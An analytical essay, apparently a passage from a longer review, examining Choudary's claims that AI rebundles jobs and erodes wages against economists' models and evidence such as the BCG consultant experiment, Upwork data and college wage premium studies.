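Suppose a lawyer costs $200 an hour and a paralegal $50, and a court filing takes either of them an hour. The paralegal also needs four hours to catch up on the case, for a total of $250, so the lawyer does the filing because it's cheaper. If an AI summary of the case cuts the catching up to one hour, the paralegal's cost falls to $100 and the firm moves the task. A person still prepares the filing in an hour, so its exposure score could be zero, but both jobs have changed. AI that only reduces the context lost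 when a task changes hands can therefore rebundle jobs without automating anything in them, which is the strongest support for Choudary in this literature.

When a machine takes over a task, the effect on the job depends on what the machine's operator has to know. If the machine has a standardised interface, people can supply its input and use its output without knowing the rest of the case, so the firm can split the job at that point. If the operator needs the jobholder's knowledge of the case, the job tends to take on more tasks instead. Gans derives the second result for jobs in the middle of the range of expertise, if the number of different jobs stays the same.

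As technology gradually improves, a job's tasks can change noticeably well before the firm saves much. Because these savings are so small, calculations based on Hulten's theorem can ignore reorganisation after a small change in technology. Standardised interfaces produce abrupt changes, and so does any change in the number of distinct jobs, since a firm can't create half a role. Gans warned in an earlier version of the paper that a wage study ignoring job redesign can get the direction of AI's effect wrong.

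A strong bundle can also protect a senior job while the junior one disappears. A law partner may keep their job because it depends on knowing the client, while an associate loses theirs because the partner now uses AI to review the documents. This would fit the drop in hiring of young workers in the ADP payroll data, though those data don't show who or what took over the juniors' tasks.

### Jobs with few tasks

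The number of tasks in a job matters too. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas and a co-author imagine a firm that must spend $10 million to automate one task. The firm saves the whole wage if that is the worker's only remaining task, but it still needs the worker if there are 19 others. Firms therefore have more reason to automate jobs with few tasks, and Imas worries more about truck drivers than management consultants, even though consultants have higher exposure scores.

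Choudary relies on a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb named after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, output is the quality of every task multiplied together, so one bad task can ruin the whole. If a machine takes over five of ten tasks, the worker has twice as long for each of the other five. If that doubles the quality of each, output rises 32-fold, provided the machine does its tasks as well as the worker did. Even if the machine did each of its tasks only half as well, output would not fall. Doubling is a generous assumption, since spending twice as long with a client rarely makes the advice twice as good. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), scores that simply add up tasks will overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way.

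Higher productivity doesn't guarantee more jobs, however. Imas points out that if a firm's customers buy little more when prices fall, the firm will need fewer workers.

Counting a job's tasks is harder than the argument implies. Truck drivers also inspect vehicles, secure loads and keep logs, and whoever writes the list decides whether the job counts as one task or four. The driver's prospects depend on whether someone else could easily do the rest once a machine drives. The consultant's job may be safe only for a time. As one reader of Imas's essay observed, automation gradually reduces a job with many tasks to a few, so the worker could become steadily more valuable until the firm suddenly has reason to automate what is left.

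### Early evidence of rebundling

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork, provides direct evidence that AI is regrouping tasks. It examines which tasks clients request together on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and classes a pair of tasks as uncommon if it appeared in fewer than 200 postings before generative AI. Uncommon pairs make up 8.4% of the pairs in AI-related postings and 2.4% in others. Nearly all of them combine two tasks that were each already familiar. The most common type combines an AI task with a traditional one.

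Part of the gap comes from how the comparison defines an AI-related posting, which is one that asks for AI skills or tools. Chin and colleagues caution against concluding that AI has broadly caused traditional tasks to recombine with one another. The postings also describe projects, which a client can redefine each time, whereas an employer who changes a permanent job has to deal with the person who holds it.

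### Where this leaves Choudary's claim

In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, a 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Gans defends task analysis as the right place to start. He argues that an exposure score shows where to look, but that people go wrong when they treat a job as a checklist and cross off the exposed items. He imagines a radiologist who reads images and consults with physicians, while a separate technical employee looks after the software. Once AI reads the images, the hospital could combine consultation and oversight of the AI in one broad role or give them to two specialists. After seeing a score, Gans would ask six questions, including whether firms will redraw the job, what expertise remains, and how far demand will grow.

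For Choudary, the question that matters is whether the role will still exist. The economists' models support his view that two jobs with the same exposure score can have different futures, and that a job can change a great deal while people go on doing all its tasks. But the economists reached these results by analysing tasks, so here too his criticism applies to the scores rather than to task-based economics as a whole. They also attach conditions that he leaves out. A job is split up when its tasks are easy to separate, but the same AI may leave another job intact because its tasks are hard to separate or someone has to answer for the result.

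Choudary adds an account of power inside organisations. The bundling models are mostly about which grouping of tasks costs least, and only slightly about who gets to decide. Choudary recalls that people who mastered Excel gained influence in the 1990s, as firms began to model decisions that managers had once made by instinct. He expects AI to shift decisions in the same way, and agents to gradually weaken people's positions by taking over work their teams used to need from them. Garicano, who discusses authority in his essay, thinks people will keep the final say because firms can fire managers and courts can hold them liable, but neither can yet do this to an AI agent.

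## Why keeping a job may not preserve its pay

Choudary's third claim is that when AI helps people work better, it can also make them easier to replace, so they keep their jobs but earn less. He calls the belief that a secure job means secure pay the stable-salary fallacy. His example is session musicians, who he says have had more recording work than ever since streaming arrived, but at rates that no longer justify the effort.

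In *AI won't eat your job, but it will eat your salary*, he frames the loss in terms of the skill premium, the ratio of skilled workers' wages to unskilled workers' wages. He describes four possible outcomes when AI augments a job:

| Outcome | What happens | Skill premium |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | AI helps, but the worker produces little more and takes on no better tasks | Unchanged |
| Value migration | The worker produces much more or moves up to more valuable tasks | Rises |
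| Commoditization | AI supplies the specialized part of the work, or lets many more people do it | Falls |
| Eventual substitution | Workers' use of the tool generates data that trains it to do the task alone | Disappears with the job |

He expects the status quo to be the least common outcome and thinks commoditization very likely.

The essay's title is about salary, but its argument is about the ratio of skilled to unskilled pay, which can fall while salaries rise. If skilled and unskilled wages go from 100 and 50 to 110 and 80, this premium falls from 2 to about 1.4, though both groups earn more. One reader objected in a comment on the essay that rising productivity must eventually raise what people can buy, through higher pay or lower prices. For skilled pay to fall, newcomers generally have to compete for work that isn't growing fast enough to employ everyone. Choudary includes this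 condition in his definition of commoditization but doesn't say how often it holds. In an earlier essay, *Slow-burn AI* (December 2023), he called commoditization inevitable under augmentation unless skilled workers find entirely new uses for AI or AI develops in ways that favour them.

### Three sources of the premium

Choudary traces the skill premium to specialized skill, continued learning and management. In logging, his example of lost specialized skill, swinging an axe well took years of practice until the chainsaw let beginners do nearly as well as experts. The chainsaw's arrival was a one-time change, and after a certain point an axeman had little left to learn. Doctors and lawyers keep learning throughout their careers, which should keep them ahead of newcomers.

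He argues that AI threatens this advantage too, because it improves as people use it. A doctor who corrects an AI diagnosis supplies training data for the next version. He cites Ping An Good Doctor, a Chinese telehealth service whose AI, he says, began by assisting doctors and now beats them at many tasks. This mechanism is less certain than he suggests, because business contracts often forbid AI companies to train on customers' data. Models can still improve without that data.

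Choudary uses "management" to mean planning the work and deciding who or what does each part. He expects AI agents to erode the premium for this too, starting with junior managers.

### Uber, Shein and the algorithm

Choudary argues that when workers' skills earn a lower premium, the workers also lose bargaining power if one company runs the market where they find customers. His main example is London taxi drivers. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) note in *The Turing Transformation* that most of these drivers study for three or four years to pass the Knowledge, a test of the city's streets. Google Maps gave anyone with a phone much the same ability to navigate. Uber then combined maps with an app that found passengers, set the price and assigned the rides. Drivers had to accept its terms, sometimes without knowing the destination, or lose the passengers who booked through it.

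London's transport authority already set black-cab fares before Uber arrived, and only licensed black cabs may pick up passengers who hail them in the street. Uber's drivers work under a different licence that doesn't require the Knowledge, the test of London's streets that black-cab drivers must pass. The cabbies' premium therefore came partly from the rules about who could sell rides, and navigation software alone might have hurt them much less.

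Choudary calls jobs like Uber driving "below the algorithm" because software assigns the work and sets its terms. People "above the algorithm" decide what the software does or use it to direct others, as Uber's pricing staff do. Exposure scores don't measure this difference. A language model could speed up only a few of a driver's tasks, yet software sets almost all the terms of the driver's work.

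Choudary says clothing factories have become far more productive over the past two decades, but that clothing companies like Shein, which decide what to make, when and how much, have taken almost all the gain. He explains this using the economist David Ricardo's theory of rent. If good farmland is scarce and farmers compete for it, a better plough mostly benefits landowners, because farmers who can grow more will bid more for the land. In the same way, factories compete for Shein's orders.

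Choudary gives no figures for Shein's profits, the factories' margins or the workers' wages. He also leaves out the possibility that shoppers receive a good part of the gain, as Shein's low prices suggest.

### Does AI still help weaker workers most?

The claim that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers is the easiest part of the argument to test. Choudary relies on what he calls an "HBS study", an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) reported it in a working paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. Each consultant first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it.

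The researchers gave about half of the consultants 18 tasks from the development of a new shoe, all chosen to suit GPT-4. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. Consultants who scored in the bottom half on the first task improved by 43%, and those in the top half by 17%. Choudary reports that this cut the gap between the two halves from over 20% to 4%. The starting scores he quotes, 4.5 and 5.2, don't fit those figures, since gains of 43% and 17% would have put the weaker half ahead.

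The published version by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) still finds that the weaker half gained more, but Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) gives the gains as 31% for the weaker half and 11% for the stronger. Both pairs of figures probably overstate how much AI narrowed the gap, because they come from comparing consultants' scores with AI to their own scores on an earlier, different task. Some people who did badly on the first task were unlucky and would have done relatively better on the second without AI.

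Even the "weaker" consultants had got into a firm that accepts about 1% of applicants, so the experiment can't show that AI lets unskilled people do a consultant's job. It also didn't measure pay. The other consultants worked on a business case where GPT-4's answers tended to be misleading. About 84% of those without AI got the right answer, against 71% of those with AI and 60% of those with both AI and training. Knowing when to distrust the tool was still valuable in 2023, though models have improved greatly since then.

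*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that compares people with different levels of education, which is closer to what Choudary needs. In late 2025, 1,174 adults in Argentina answered a fictional boss's email about a business problem. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. With an assistant built on GPT-4.1, the gap was 0.139, about three-quarters smaller.

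Participants then answered questions about the problem without AI. The less educated people who had used AI earlier did slightly better than those who hadn't, but they again trailed the more educated AI users, by 0.2 standard deviations. So some of the levelling lasted only while people had the tool, which could strengthen its supplier's position.

Evidence from actual workplaces is mixed on whether AI narrows the gaps between workers. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which AI raised productivity by 15% on average and by 30% or more among novices, with little effect on the most experienced. They also cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced developers, and a trial in Kenya in which AI advice helped stronger entrepreneurs and hurt weaker ones. AI may narrow gaps when people can use its answers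 as they are, but widen them when people have to choose among its suggestions.

Skill with AI may become a source of higher pay. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with either a language model or traditional materials. People who were good at getting useful answers from the model and checking them gained from using it, while those who were bad at this gained little or did worse. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict who gained. The finding resembles Choudary's exception for skilled workers who find new uses for AI. The advantage from skill with AI may not last either, since giving participants diagrams of the subject's main concepts made their results more equal.

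### What wages show so far

Choudary says most economic indicators miss commoditization because they measure continuity. That is true of headcounts, but commoditization should eventually show up in wages, and one common wage measure has moved in the direction he predicts. Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) quotes a study in which the US college wage premium fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026. If, as is usual, these figures are differences in logarithms, graduates went from earning about 87% more than people without degrees to about 78% more.

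Wage growth slowed most in occupations with high AI exposure, which employ many graduates. The study attributes about 28% of the fall in the graduate wage premium to this slowdown, leaving most of the fall to other causes. Slower growth also doesn't mean graduates' pay fell. The study links wages to AI through a task-based exposure score, so some of the best wage evidence for Choudary depends on the kind of measure he rejects.

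Other data suggest that experience is becoming more valuable. In February 2026, Scott Davis of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas reported that wages were rising in AI-exposed occupations that pay more for experience. Among occupations where experienced workers earn little more than beginners, wages grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI, according to the Dallas Express. Davis's explanation is that AI can reproduce what people learn from textbooks but not what they learn on the job.

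The shrinking premium for education is what Choudary would expect, but rising returns to experience are the opposite of what he predicts for continued learning. Part of that rise could be misleading, because average pay goes up when firms hire fewer beginners, even if nobody gets a raise.

### Workers in the same occupation

Freund and Mann (2025) examine a related problem with averages in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, a paper from the research institute RFBerlin. They model workers who differ in how good they are at each of a job's tasks. When AI takes over one task, everyone in the job spends more time on the rest. The resulting change in a worker's pay is roughly

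share of time the task took × (skill at the remaining tasks − skill at the automated task)

plus an effect common to the whole occupation. Skills here are in logarithms, so small differences are close to percentages. Suppose document processing takes 40% of lawyers' time. A lawyer who is 30% better with clients than with documents gains about 12%, and a colleague with the opposite strengths loses about 12%, before the common effect.

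Freund and Mann estimated workers' skills from the job histories of a group of Americans surveyed since 1979, then projected what would happen if language models fully automated the processing and analysis of records. In this projection, average wages rose in the most exposed occupations, such as financial clerks, but the people already in those jobs lost pay on average. Specialists in records left for worse-paid work, while those who were better with customers stayed and gained. The largest gains went to newcomers who had been kept out by their weakness with records.

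These projections support Choudary's view that pay can change greatly without job losses. They also support his distrust of standard indicators, since a rising average can hide individual losses. They don't support the idea that skilled people will generally earn less. The model may overstate the gains for newcomers because it lets people change occupation at no cost. Only 18% of its workers stay in the same occupation from one year to the next, compared with 63% in the data.

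### Whether AI removes the expert tasks

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that automation's effect on a job's pay depends on which tasks it removes. If it removes the easier tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. If it removes the expert tasks, more people can do the job, so employment grows and pay falls.

Their main historical comparison is between bookkeeping clerks and inventory clerks, both highly exposed to computers. Computers took over the simpler bookkeeping tasks, and the bookkeepers' pay rose as their numbers fell. Computers took over the inventory clerks' most expert tasks. Employment of inventory clerks more than doubled, and their real wages fell by 13%, according to MIT Sloan.

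Inventory clerks support Choudary's argument better than Shein does, because the figures show their pay falling while the occupation grew. Bookkeepers had similar exposure, but their pay rose and their occupation shrank. Choudary's categories of value migration and commoditization allow for both outcomes, but he gives no comparable rule for predicting which will occur.

The rule also shows that Choudary's contrast between automation and augmentation depends on whose job one considers. Google Maps automated the cabbie's most expert task and so augmented amateur drivers. A task-based model can therefore represent the cabbie's commoditization as the automation of one expert task within a job that survives.

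### Who receives the gains

Agrawal and colleagues use the same taxi example but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They accept that taxi drivers' wages fell but stress that navigation software opened the work to far more people. They expect something similar in medicine. If AI could diagnose illness, doctors might lose some of their advantage, while nurses, who are far more numerous, could take on better-paid work.

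In their model, a job has two tasks, and only specialists can do one of them well. Suppose a specialist does both and produces $100 a day. Other workers aren't productive enough at the expert task to get the job, so they earn $60 elsewhere. AI then takes over the expert task at a cost of $30 per worker, and anyone who concentrates on the other task can produce $150. If firms compete for workers, everyone can earn up to $120, so both groups gain even though the skill premium disappears.

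The result requires a large group of workers who lack the rare skill. If everyone already has it, AI doesn't open the job to anyone new, and wages can fall. The model also keeps the product's price fixed however many people join, whereas in a real taxi market more drivers can push fares down. Specialists can lose pay even if no firm adopts AI, because the option of adopting it gives employers more bargaining power over wages. Choudary could use this point, since no measure of AI use would detect the loss.

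Market power can reverse the hopeful result. Suppose one company controls the AI and charges $90 per worker instead of $30. Other workers are back to $60, specialists can earn no more than the $100 they produce without AI, and the AI's owner takes the gains. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether AI companies will have that much power. Freund and Mann assume that competition leaves employers with no profit, so their model can't be used to study this question. Choudary's main addition to the economists' work on pay is to put the question at the centre of his account.

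His taxi example also suggests that the company that makes the AI may not be the one that gains the most from it. Google built the maps, but Uber controlled access to passengers. But most office workers don't find their work through a platform, and a salaried accountant can take a better offer from another firm. How closely their pay follows the taxi driver's depends on how many employers compete to hire them, which Choudary doesn't examine.
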